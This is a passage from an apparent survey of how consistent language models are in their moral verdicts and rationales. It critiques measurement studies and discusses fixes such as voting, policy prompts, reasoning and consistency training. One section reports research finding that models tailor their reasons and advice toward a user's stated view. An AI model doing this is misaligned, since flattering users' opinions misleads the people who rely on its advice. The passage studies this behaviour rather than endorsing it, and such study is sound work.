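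## Whether the reasons stay the same

Several researchers have tried to measure how steady a model's reasons are, as distinct from its verdicts, but they measured quite different things.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. Suppose the patient has seizures but keeps driving, and the law requires doctors to report such cases. A tester asks a model twice whether the doctor should report him. There are four possible combinations:

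| Verdict | Rationale | The two answers | What the tester learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both say "report", because of the danger to other drivers | The model repeats its stated position | Whether that reason produced the verdict |
| Same | Different | Both say "report", one because of the danger and one because of the law | The verdict survives a change of stated reason | Whether the model accepts both reasons |
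| Different | Same | Both discuss the danger, but only one finds it serious enough | The stated reason does not settle the verdict | Whether the weights changed or an unstated reason decided |
| Different | Different | One says "report" because of the danger, the other "keep silent" because patients must be able to trust doctors | The model can argue for either side | Whether the case is close, or the model fits its reasons to its verdict |

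Different reasons for the same verdict need not conflict. The danger and the law may each be enough to justify a report. If a model treats both reasons as sufficient but mentions one at random in each short answer, two of its answers will give different reasons half the time, even though its view has not changed. Two answers conflict only if one denies something the other relies on, for instance if one cites the danger and the other rules out any justification for breaking a confidence except a legal duty.

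A tester can check this by removing one reason at a time. If no law requires a report but the patient still drives, a model that treats the danger as sufficient should still answer "report". If he has stopped driving but the law still applies, a model that treats the law as sufficient should give the same answer. If neither reason applies, the verdict should change. It also helps to ask for every relevant consideration, because a one-sentence explanation has room for only one.

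### Comparing principles by similarity

SaGE, the method that Bonagiri and colleagues use to compare rules of thumb, produces a single score in five steps:

1. A language model, Vicuna-13b, writes five paraphrases of a moral question. A filter keeps those that preserve the meaning but change the wording enough.
2. The model under test answers every paraphrase.
3. A language model reads each question with its answer and writes the rule of thumb they imply, such as "You should keep a secret unless someone's life is at risk".
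4. Another model converts each rule into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together.
5. A program compares every pair of embeddings and calculates the graph entropy of the resulting network, in which each rule is a point and each similarity is the strength of a link.

The program uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of rules $i$ and $j$, and there are $n$ rules, the main quantities are:

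$$f_i = \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij} \qquad p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_k f_k} \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_i f_i}{n(n-1)}$$

For each rule $i$, $f_i$ is its total similarity to the other rules, and $p_i$ is $f_i$ divided by the sum of these totals. $H$ is the entropy of the $p_i$, and $\lambda$ is the mean similarity.

Suppose three answers yield three rules, two of them nearly the same, with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Each rule's similarities to the other two add up to 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6, so the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The entropy of these shares is 1.055, and the maximum for three rules is $\log 3$, or 1.099, so the ratio is 0.96. Multiplying the ratio by the mean similarity of 0.50 gives 0.48.

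The product is close to the mean similarity because the entropy ratio is close to 1, as it usually will be. The ratio is exactly 1 whenever every rule has the same total similarity to the others, whether the rules all agree or all disagree. It is also 1 when four rules split into two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. If four of five rules have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the fifth, the ratio falls only to 0.92. A tester could therefore report just the mean similarity and lose little information.

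The paper's printed formula cannot have produced the reported scores, which range from 0.24 to 0.68. It omits the minus sign in the entropy and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1.48 for this example. Restoring the minus sign gives 0.52, but the score would then fall as the rules became more alike and reach 0 when they were identical. The reported scores broadly rise with the paper's other measures of similarity, so they are probably close to the product.

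Bonagiri and colleagues tested eleven models on 50,000 questions, which were paraphrases of 10,000 originals. They ran the two OpenAI models on only a tenth of the set. They calculated the score once from the answers themselves and once from the extracted rules:

| Model | Score from answers | Score from rules |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.243 | 0.252 |
| OPT-13b | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.405 | 0.407 |
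| Falcon-7b | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.681 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |

The paper's highest headline score, 0.681, is for the models' answers. On the rules, which are the point of the method, GPT-4 scored below Falcon-7b, a much weaker model. The scores are not percentages of consistent answers, and a model that gave the same vague answer to every version would score very well. All these models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

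To validate the score, three people judged whether pairs of answers had the same meaning for 500 selected items. SaGE's correlation with their judgments was 0.56 when calculated from answers and 0.59 when calculated from rules, compared with 0.52 and 0.53 for BERTScore, an existing similarity measure. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about 35% of the variation. Because the raters compared what the answers meant and not the reasons in them, the result supports SaGE more as a measure of similar answers than of similar reasons.

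The extracted rule may also be one that the tested model would not accept. The instructions for the extracting model include an example in which someone asks when a losing battle is worth fighting, and the answer is never. The rule given for this exchange is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win," although the answer did not mention cowardice.

Embeddings can also miss a negation. An embedding represents a sentence as a list of numbers, much of which reflects the sentence's subject and vocabulary. "You should break a promise to help your family" and "You should not break a promise to help your family" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close together although the rules are opposites. A model that reversed its principle would then get a high consistency score. Bonagiri and colleagues used an embedding model trained on data that includes contradictory sentence pairs, which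 may reduce the problem. A tester can check for the problem in advance by comparing the embeddings of a few dozen rules with those of their negations. If these pairs are nearly as similar as true paraphrases, the method is unsuitable for detecting reversals.

### Looking for contradictions

*Incoherent by Design?* translates models' answers into modal logic and looks for conflicts between the translations. Modal logic, like other formal logic, handles negation exactly, and it adds symbols for "necessarily", "possibly" and "obligatory" to ordinary logic. Human annotators and agents built on Google's Gemini translated the answers together.

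The study's four scenarios involve deciding whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who wants to know where her late husband is, how to divide a library budget, which of two hospital programs to fund, and whether to dismiss a remorseful employee. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions in the spirit of each of three ethical theories. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by their effects on overall well-being, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Three models answered each of the 36 questions. The researchers compared only answers to questions about the same scenario and theory, which gave them 108 pairs.

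The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is seven of nine pairs, all from the dementia scenario under deontology. The rates for each scenario imply 19 conflicts in all 108 pairs, or 18%. Deontology accounts for nine of them, utilitarianism for seven and virtue ethics for three. (The paper prints overall averages of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, but its own rows give 19% and 8%.)

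Even 18% is probably too high, because the three examples that the main text works through are not clear contradictions. In the dementia scenario, two questions use the words "Is this morally correct?" In the first, "this" refers to lying, described as a violation of the duty to tell the truth. In the second, it refers to telling the truth, described as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama-3.1-8B replied that the first answer depends on motivations and consequences, and that the second depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term consequences. The paper counts these replies as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but both replies can be true at once, so they don't contradict each other.

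In the library example, according to one question, funding small rural branches would do far more good than adding convenience in the city. According to another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should take that difference into account. Llama called the rural funding morally justifiable and correct, and in its other answer said that favoring the busy branches could be justifiable too. The translators translated the first judgment as an obligation, which rules out the alternative. The contradiction came from this translation, since an act can be right without being the only right option.

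The employee example is closer to a real conflict. In one of Llama's answers, dismissal may be the only right option if the company allows no exceptions. In another, exploring alternatives is "crucial". The two answers are still consistent if the manager looks for an alternative and finds none.

The study's design also limits what it can show. The paper describes its questions as differing only in surface phrasing, but they were written to emphasize different duties, effects or virtues, which makes many of them contrast cases. None of them names the theory, so the models had no instruction to stay within it. Each set contains only three answers, and no question was run more than once, so there is no measure of how much the answers vary by chance. The models have only 7 to 20 billion parameters and are poor evidence about larger ones.

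The approach would work better with a stricter rule for recording conflicts. A tester should identify a claim that one answer asserts and the other denies, about the same act and given the same facts. A second person should then try to describe a situation in which both answers are true, and if that person succeeds, the tester should drop the conflict.

### Which kind of reason a model gives

A tester can label the kind of reason each explanation contains instead of comparing whole explanations. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 1,200 scenarios in four written steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and integrate the analysis. Another model labeled each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, and two that base morality on what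 people could agree to.

The leading theory changed between one step and the next 55–58% of the time, and only 16–18% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout. These figures describe changes within a single answer, not differences between repeated answers. A model that moved from duty to consequences and back in the same way on every run would appear unstable by this measure, even though its reasons were the same each time. The measure would also fail to detect the inconsistency of a model that appealed only to duty on one run and only to consequences on another. Some of the switching may come from the prompt, which asked for multiple perspectives at the third step, where all three models shifted toward utilitarianism.

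The labels are not very decisive either. The leading theory in a step typically received about 35 points, when an even split would give each theory 20, so a small shift can change the leader. The sequence of leaders still shows some pattern. If the leader at each step were chosen at random from three theories, it would change 67% of the time and stay the same throughout in only 4% of answers.

Three human annotators divided the points much as the model did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86. But similarity is high whenever both sides spread their points widely. For example, someone who gave every theory 20 points would reach 0.93 against a label of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15. The 0.86 average therefore doesn't establish that the annotators and the model agreed on the leading theory.

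There is little evidence that switching theories is a fault. The annotators judged 94% of the switches they saw to be logically justified, and they scored answers with and without switches about the same for coherence, at about 81 out of 100. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy on benchmark questions fell from 60.8% to 53.4% when the models had to use a single theory in all four steps.

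Models changed their judgment more often when the answer being challenged had switched theories (88% of persuasion attempts) than when it had not (68%). But the 120 attempts involved only 40 answers, with three attempts on each, and the significance test treats all 120 as independent.

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six chatbots the same 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing five times within five hours, in a different order each time. Each description was written to violate one foundation in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The chatbots rated how wrong each act was and explained the rating in one sentence.

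According to the abstract, the study measured the test-retest reliability of explanations, but the reliability figures are for the ratings. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings follow the same pattern every time and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. It also varied by topic, with Gemini scoring 0.60 for violations of sanctity but 0.05 for violations of loyalty. The prompt included an instruction that responses should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made the chatbots more consistent than they would be with ordinary users.

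Oliver and colleagues checked only whether each explanation appealed to the foundation that the description was meant to violate. Between 62% and 76% did, depending on the chatbot. This does not show whether a chatbot gave the same explanation twice. If the rate was 76% in each of two runs, both runs could appeal to the same foundation for as few as 53% of the descriptions or as many as all of them. At 62%, the minimum is 24%.

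The mismatch between ratings and explanations was clearest for sanctity. Most of the chatbots rated sanctity violations very consistently, but only 22–40% of their explanations appealed to sanctity. In the rest, they may have repeated the same reason or given different ones. Oliver and colleagues published all the raw responses, so someone could check by comparing the explanations across runs.

Anyone who uses these explanations should relabel them first, because the labeling program's reported accuracy of 88% is inflated. The program kept a keyword-based label if it matched the intended foundation and sent the remaining explanations to a trained classifier, so 1,903 of the 2,700 labels (70%) were guaranteed to count as correct.

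### Stated values and judgments of cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* uses two tests from moral foundations theory to check whether models' judgments of cases match the values they state. On a questionnaire, models rate how much abstract values such as fairness matter. They also rate how wrong particular acts are in 68 short scenarios. Someone who calls fairness highly relevant but sees nothing wrong with a marathon runner taking a shortcut would count as a hypocrite.

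GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 completed both instruments up to 200 times each, half the time with the questionnaire first. After the researchers discarded invalid responses, 189 runs remained for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. They tested whether the values stated in a run predicted the judgments in the same run. In an earlier study of people, stated values explained 17–38% of the variation in judgments, and each value predicted judgments of the matching kind of violation. For the two models, stated values explained only 1–10%, and the values that predicted judgments mostly didn't match the kind of violation being judged. Claude's answers about purity, for example, predicted its judgments of every kind of violation.

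The comparison is unfair to the models. People who answer a questionnaire differ in their values, and those differences show up in their judgments, whereas repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. A model might rate fairness as very important and condemn cheating severely on every run, apart from small random deviations. Its values and judgments would fit together perfectly, but a deviation in one would not predict a deviation in the other, so its values would explain almost none of the variation in its judgments.

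Claude 2.1 is an extreme example of the problem. When the questionnaire came first, as it did in 99 of the 158 runs, the model's answers to the 30 items never changed from run to run, so they couldn't predict anything. The low figures are therefore compatible with hypocrisy, but a coherent model with fixed values would also produce them.

Comparing the levels of the answers directly would be more informative, by checking whether a model that rates fairness as highly relevant also condemns the runner. Comparing many different models would also work, since their values may differ as people's do.

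### Reasons that fit the user's view

Three of the four models that Tennant and colleagues tested moved their advice slightly toward the user's stated view. The researchers argue that models adapt their reasons as well as their verdicts, and they call this "moral deliberative sycophancy". A model could adapt its reasons without changing its verdict by giving two users the same advice but giving each one mainly the reasons that support their own opinion.

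In the conversation about cheap charity supplies made in a sweatshop, the user said they should buy them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave reasons for that choice, then presented the opposing view. When it finally advised the user to go ahead, it mentioned that they "already" felt buying the supplies was the most practical choice. The user's opinion has no bearing on whether sweatshop labor is acceptable.

Tennant and colleagues had a language model flag any reply that seemed to rationalize the user's view, giving it example phrases such as "Since you have decided to proceed". It flagged more replies in conversations where the user had stated a view, especially in the reply immediately afterwards. It also flagged more replies from the models whose verdicts moved most toward the user's view.

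The pattern fits their argument, but the judge's flags are only a loose measure of whether the reasons changed. The judge was given the action under discussion and the model's reply, but not the user's stated view, so it could not check whether the reasons matched that view. It also flagged replies in conversations where the user had stated no view. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest matching the rationalization to the user's view in future work. They checked their numerical ratings against human readers but report no such check for these flags.

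Some of the flagged language may also be harmless. For example, the judge flagged a reply that advised an artist to think of an ordinary job as a "patron" of his art. If taking the job is sensible anyway, the comparison may be a kind way to help him accept it.

A more direct test would give the model the same dilemma in two conversations, one with a user who favors the action and one with a user who opposes it. The tester would then list the considerations in each reply without knowing which user had received it. If the model tells both users about the sweatshop workers and the people the charity helps, and gives each consideration the same importance in both replies, its reasons have stayed the same even if its tone differs. Repeating each conversation would show how much the lists vary by chance.

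### A scoring sheet for rationales

The same kind of comparison works for any two answers to one case. The table compares two imagined answers to the doctor's case, this time set in a place with no reporting law and with a patient who has ignored two warnings to stop driving.

| Item | Run 1: "report" | Run 2: "keep silent" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations cited | Danger to others, the patient's trust, the ignored warnings | Danger to others, the patient's trust, the risk that other patients will hide their seizures | Two shared out of four |
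| Weights | Danger above trust | Trust above danger | Reversed |
| Principle stated | Break a confidence if nothing else will prevent serious harm | Keep a confidence unless the patient has ignored a clear warning | Different |
| Verdict that the principle yields | Report | Report | Run 2's principle yields run 1's verdict |

The last row is the most useful. The two principles differ, but on these facts both support reporting the patient, so the second answer's verdict contradicts its principle. A similarity score would have shown only that the principles differ. The sheet reveals the faulty step, but it can't establish that reporting the patient is morally right.

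To fill in the sheet, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model for its verdict, every consideration it thinks relevant, which of them matter most, and a general principle with any exceptions. Use the same protocol each time.
2. Have two people list the considerations and weights independently, without seeing the other run. They should treat different phrasings of one consideration as the same, and record whether it counts for or against the act. This prevents a negation from passing unnoticed.
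3. Give each principle, with the facts of the case but without the model's verdict, to someone who has not read the answers. That person decides whether the principle supports the act, opposes it or leaves the matter open.
4. Compare the result with the verdicts from both runs. If a principle yields the opposite of its own run's verdict, the model has misapplied it. If it fits its own run but not the other, the two runs rest on conflicting principles.
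5. Repeat the comparison on a contrast case that removes the consideration the model called most important.

As with verdicts, the effect of rewording on reasons should be measured against a noise floor, which is how much the reasons vary between runs of the same wording. If two runs of the same wording share 60% of their considerations on average, and runs of different wordings share 55%, rewording reduces the overlap by only 5 percentage points.

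The tester should separately count principles that fit either verdict. For example, "Weigh the interests of everyone involved" is compatible with both reporting the patient and keeping silent, so it can't conflict with the verdict on another run. If the tester scored such principles as consistent, a model could get a perfect score by giving only principles this vague.

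## Steadying answers without retraining

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it. It can still change the model's settings, ask the same question several times, put a rule in the prompt or have the model reason for longer. Which of these helps depends on whether the answers vary because of chance, wording or protocol.

### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature reduces the effect of chance. Bonagiri and colleagues used 500 of their moral questions to test whether it also reduces the effect of wording. At each of several temperatures, they collected five answers to the same question and one answer to each of five paraphrases. They scored both sets with SaGE, their measure of how similar the answers are. Answers to the same question became less similar as the temperature rose, while answers to the paraphrases were about equally dissimilar at every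 temperature.

One would expect this if the differences between paraphrases already outweighed chance. At a low temperature a model reliably gives the most likely answer to each paraphrase, but those answers can still differ. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that consistency is intrinsic to a model and that sampling settings can't fix inconsistency. That seems right for inconsistency between paraphrases, though temperature can change which verdict is more common, as it did for DeepSeek V3.1 in the insider-trading scenario.

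Several recent models no longer support a temperature setting. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers also have to remove the option that returns token probabilities, which leaves resampling as the main way to find out how close a model was to giving a different answer. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same of Claude 5 Sonnet. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for one of these models may therefore believe they have limited randomness when the setting has had no effect.

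### Taking a majority vote

A majority vote also works on chance, and it needs no special setting. The program puts the same question to the model 15 times, say, and reports the verdict that wins. If the model answers "permissible" with probability $p$ on each independent run, and there are only two verdicts, the chance that "permissible" wins is:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k}$$

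The table shows how much this helps at different leanings.

| Runs favoring one verdict | Two single answers disagree | That verdict wins a 15-run vote | Two such votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 65.4% | 45.3% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 78.7% | 33.5% |
| 70% | 42.0% | 95.0% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 32.0% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 18.0% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If a model gives the same verdict in 90% of runs, a 15-run vote practically eliminates disagreement. At 60%, two users who each get the result of a 15-run vote will still receive opposite verdicts a third of the time. Reducing that to below 5% would take about 95 runs per question, or about 380 if the model favors one verdict only 55% of the time. Voting therefore takes few runs when the model already leans clearly one way, but many on close calls, which are the cases that need it. Voting also helps only if the answers vary between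 runs. At temperature 0 the 15 runs would mostly repeat one answer, so counting them would add nothing.

Voting can't remove a shift caused by wording, and it may make one more visible. If the true rates of "permissible" for the two wordings of Ana's case are 60% and 40%, single answers differ 52% of the time. Taking a 15-run vote on each wording raises this to 66%, because a vote is more likely than a single answer to match the side its wording favors. With enough runs, the two votes would almost always differ. When both wordings favor the same side, voting makes the shift less visible. If rewording lowers the rate from 95% to 70%, single answers differ 32% of the time but the votes differ only 5% of the time, even though the model is as sensitive to wording as before.

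To reduce the effect of wording, the program has to spread the votes over several paraphrases of the question, for instance by running each of five paraphrases three times. To reduce the effect of option order, it can reverse the options in half the runs. The verdict then depends much less on the wording that a user happened to type. However, another model has to write the paraphrases for every new question, and any of them may change the meaning.

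A majority verdict also needs a rationale, and the obvious ways of choosing one are unreliable. Suppose that in 15 runs on the case of the patient who drives despite his seizures, five say "report" because of the danger, four say "report" because of the law, and six say "keep silent" because patients must be able to trust doctors. "Report" wins by nine to six, but trust is the most common reason, so separate votes on verdicts and reasons would pair "report" with a reason for keeping silent. Asking the model afterwards to defend the winning verdict is little better, because it could have defended the other one just as fluently.

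The rationale should come from the runs that gave the winning verdict. Here the program can report both the danger and the law, because the two reasons are compatible. If the winning runs relied on conflicting principles, it should show the most common one and say that other winning runs relied on principles that conflict with it. It should also report the nine-to-six split and the main reason for the losing verdict, so that the doctor knows the result was close.

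### Putting a rule in the prompt

A rule that settles a case should reduce the variation in answers caused by both chance and wording. It gives one answer a larger lead in score over the others, so small score changes from rewording matter less.

Bonagiri and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. They told the model to keep in mind a rule of thumb that a person had written for each question while it answered paraphrases of that question. Its SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548, but the baseline may be an error, in which case the gain is 0.070 instead of 0.110. In the paper's main results, 0.438 is GPT-4's score and GPT-3.5's is 0.478, while the three other similarity measures listed for the baseline match GPT-3.5's main results exactly. The match also suggests that the baseline came from the main set of about 5,000 questions, whereas the test with rules used 500 handpicked ones.

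Part of the rise also comes from the method itself. SaGE compares the principles behind the answers, and a model given the same principle before every paraphrase is likely to repeat it, even if its verdicts become no steadier. Each question also came with a rule chosen to fit it, whereas a company that deploys a model has to write its rules before it knows the cases.

### Ruling under a written policy

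Companies increasingly give models a whole policy to apply, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether the models' rulings stay consistent. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) had models act as customer-service agents under Amazon's returns policy. The policy accepts products in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define the phrase. It also lists requirements such as attached tags and original packaging, but doesn't make clear whether missing one rules out a return or only reduces the refund. The researchers built 40 tasks around such gaps. The possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a referral to a human.

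Each model went through 98 scenarios three times. Two runs reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 46.7% for a Qwen model, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures overstate the models' own inconsistency, because another model played the customer and sent the agent different messages in each run. The tasks were also designed to have at least two defensible outcomes, and human annotators disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. On Marmor's argument, different rulings in such cases need not be mistakes. They still show that giving a model a policy doesn't by itself produce uniform decisions.

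Borkakoty and colleagues then added a definite rule for each ambiguity. Ratings of how well the agents followed the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. These ratings measure the quality of single conversations, so they don't show whether repeated runs agreed more often.

The clearest evidence on repeated rulings comes from contract review. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that models asked whether a contract complies with a policy gave different rulings on repeated calls, even at temperature 0. Instability clustered around ambiguous clauses, and six policies were unstable on all five contracts under at least one way of prompting. The study scores reliability as the chance that $k$ runs drawn from a larger set are all correct. This standard is strict, because if a ruling is correct in nine of ten runs, a random five of those runs will all be correct half the time. A prompt that told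 the model to work through legal reasoning steps had one of the largest drops in reliability. Breaking the decision into smaller parts did help, and 97.0% of rulings were then identical in all ten runs.

*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) takes this further by writing the policy in formal logic. The language model only has to extract the facts of the case, and a program derives the ruling from them. Since the program always derives the same ruling from the same facts, only the extraction can vary. The method made rulings robust when the researchers altered the inputs, but it helped less with subjective policies, because the model made mistakes extracting facts such as whether a message was meant to cause harm. Most moral rules are subjective in this way. A program can apply "break a confidence if nothing else will prevent serious harm" without error, but a model still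 has to decide whether the harm is serious.

#### Vague and conflicting clauses

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) looked for rules on which models disagree. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published to guide its Claude models, and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened on over 85% of them. Telling all five models to interpret a rule the same way, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced the disagreement, but the size of the reduction depended on the rule.

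Rewriting the rules worked better. He et al. took five vague rules and had a model revise them until the rulings hardly depended on the method of interpretation. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it, and the average entropy of the rulings fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new rule requires less, so a company that wanted replies to actively oppose torture would have given that up to gain consistency. A reply about a cake recipe, for example, does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it plainly meets the new one.

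Rules can also conflict, as when one requires the most helpful reply and another the safest. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the model specification (the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave) were 5 to 13 times as common. The study attributes inconsistent behavior to contradictions and vague passages in the specifications. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which summarizes this work, notes that the failures appeared even among models trained on the same specification.

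Both studies compared different models or different ways of interpreting a rule, and neither measured how often one model changes its ruling when asked again. If several models disagree about a clause, a single model will probably also vary its ruling on it, as the contract study found with ambiguous clauses, but a tester should check this by resampling.

When a policy leaves a question open, that also affects how to score a ruling. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) calls a decision underdetermined when the policy and the facts leave the outcome open, and points out that this doesn't make the opposite ruling correct. It also found a benchmark that gives different "correct" labels to identical inputs. This penalizes consistency, because a model that always rules the same way on the same input must miss at least 61 of those labels.

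#### The wording and order of the policy

A written policy is part of the prompt, and rewording it can change the rulings. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models judge 150 records of AI agents' behavior under policies reworded without changing their meaning. How much the rulings changed depended on both the model and the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four under one policy and the most sensitive under another, so a company has to run this test on the policy it uses.

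Changing the order of the rules can lower the accuracy of models that check text for violations. When *LPG* (2026) shuffled the rules, DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specially for this work, lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy. Deleting the rule that a text had violated also did not reliably change the verdict, which suggests that such models partly ignore the rules they are given. This deletion is a useful contrast case for any policy test, because if the verdict stays the same without the rule it supposedly rests on, its stability is no evidence that the model is applying the policy.

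The same problem can go unnoticed in more capable models when they agree with one another. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that moderated posts under a written policy mostly agreed, but they cited only a few of its rules, and 36.7% of the rules never came up. Worked examples of correct rulings can show a model how to use a neglected rule, and they are an alternative to training for making its rulings consistent.

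### Reasoning for longer

More reasoning before the answer could make verdicts more or less consistent. The model has more chance to identify a changed detail as irrelevant, but a longer text also has more points at which a different token can lead to a different conclusion.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) on their 1,200 original and rewritten Reddit posts. The models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, with o3-mini the steadiest at 17.2% and QwQ-32B the least steady at 22.9%. Ordinary models changed 22–28% of their verdicts between any two protocols that asked for a fixed label. Reasoning doesn't eliminate the problem, but this comparison can't establish whether it helps a little, because the ordinary models were different models and their figures come from only 100 unedited posts. The paper also presents the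 19.4% as the effect of changing the protocol, then breaks nearly the same figures down by type of rewording, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The researchers also searched 9,831 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, for signs that the model had re-checked its conclusion, and found them in 45.8%. When a model re-checked under all three protocols, its verdicts agreed across protocols 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it re-checked under none. Agreement between models fell even more, from 81.7% on the posts with the least re-checking to 24.6% on those with the most.

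Hard cases probably cause both re-checking and disagreement, so the link between them does not show that re-checking makes verdicts unstable. When one model re-checked its verdict on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2% of the time. Separating the effect of re-checking from that of difficulty would require comparing runs of one model on the same case, with and without re-checking.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, from May 2026, compares the same models with reasoning on and off. It covers five families (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5) and 100 scenarios, with three runs of each. On its ten paraphrase pairs, Claude and DeepSeek went from ten consistent pairs to nine with reasoning on, while the other three families stayed at nine or ten. Ten pairs are too few to detect an improvement or decline of ordinary size.

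Another part of the study varied details such as a person's race, religion or occupation in ten cases, with three versions of each. With reasoning on, the number of cases in which the verdict depended on the version fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. It stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. This is encouraging, but a change of one or two cases in ten could easily be chance. Evidence from written policies is also mixed. In *LPG*, reasoning raised a small Qwen model's consistency when the rules were shuffled from 79.6% to 89.1%, but the legal-reasoning prompt in *PolicyGuard* made repeated rulings less reliable.

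The amount of reasoning a model does with reasoning turned on also varies widely. At the settings used in the May study, Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen wrote 2,639. Switching reasoning on or off changed the majority verdict in 1% of cases for Claude and 9% for Qwen, but Claude had done hardly any reasoning that could have changed its verdicts.

Reasoning changed the stated justification more often than the verdict. The models labeled the ethical theory behind each answer, and these labels changed between modes in 9–19% of cases, or 1.7 to 10 times as often as the verdicts, depending on the model family. Even when the mode stayed the same, labels varied across three runs on 4–22 of the 100 cases, compared with 0–7 for verdicts. The models chose from six labels but only two verdicts, so labels had more room to vary by chance, and the ratio overstates how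 much reasoning itself changes a model's rationale.

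## Training models to be consistent

Lowering the temperature, taking majority votes and adding rules to the prompt all leave the model unchanged. A developer who can retrain the model can also reward consistency during training.

### The consistency loss and its trivial solutions

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. In consistency training, the loss measures how far apart the model's responses to related prompts are. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form as:

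$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a case, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it, such as the original wording and a variant. The term $f_\theta$ is whatever the developer compares in a model with parameters $\theta$, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases and presentations. For moral verdicts, $f_\theta$ could be the probability of answering "permissible" and $d$ the squared difference. If the model answers "permissible" 60% of the time for Ana's case and 40% of the time for a variant, the squared difference for that pair is 0.04, which is included in the average that training is meant to reduce.

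The formula doesn't refer to the right verdict, so the developer needs no answer key, but a model can also reach a loss of zero without judging cases on their merits. It could call every act permissible, say that every dilemma is difficult and depends on one's values, or judge by topic, approving of all broken promises whatever the reason for breaking them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models pick out the same moral considerations when a prompt contains distractions, and acknowledges that a model could likewise get a perfect score by producing generic, template-like content.

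Contrast cases can block these solutions, provided they are cases on which the verdict *should* change. Suppose Ana cancels her visit to Ben for a better party, with no childcare emergency. Let $p$, $p'$ and $p_c$ be the probabilities of "permissible" for the original, a variant and this contrast case. One possible loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = (p-p')^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; m-(p-p_c)\big)^2$$

The second term adds a penalty unless "permissible" becomes less likely by at least $m$ in the contrast case, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. The table uses $m = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

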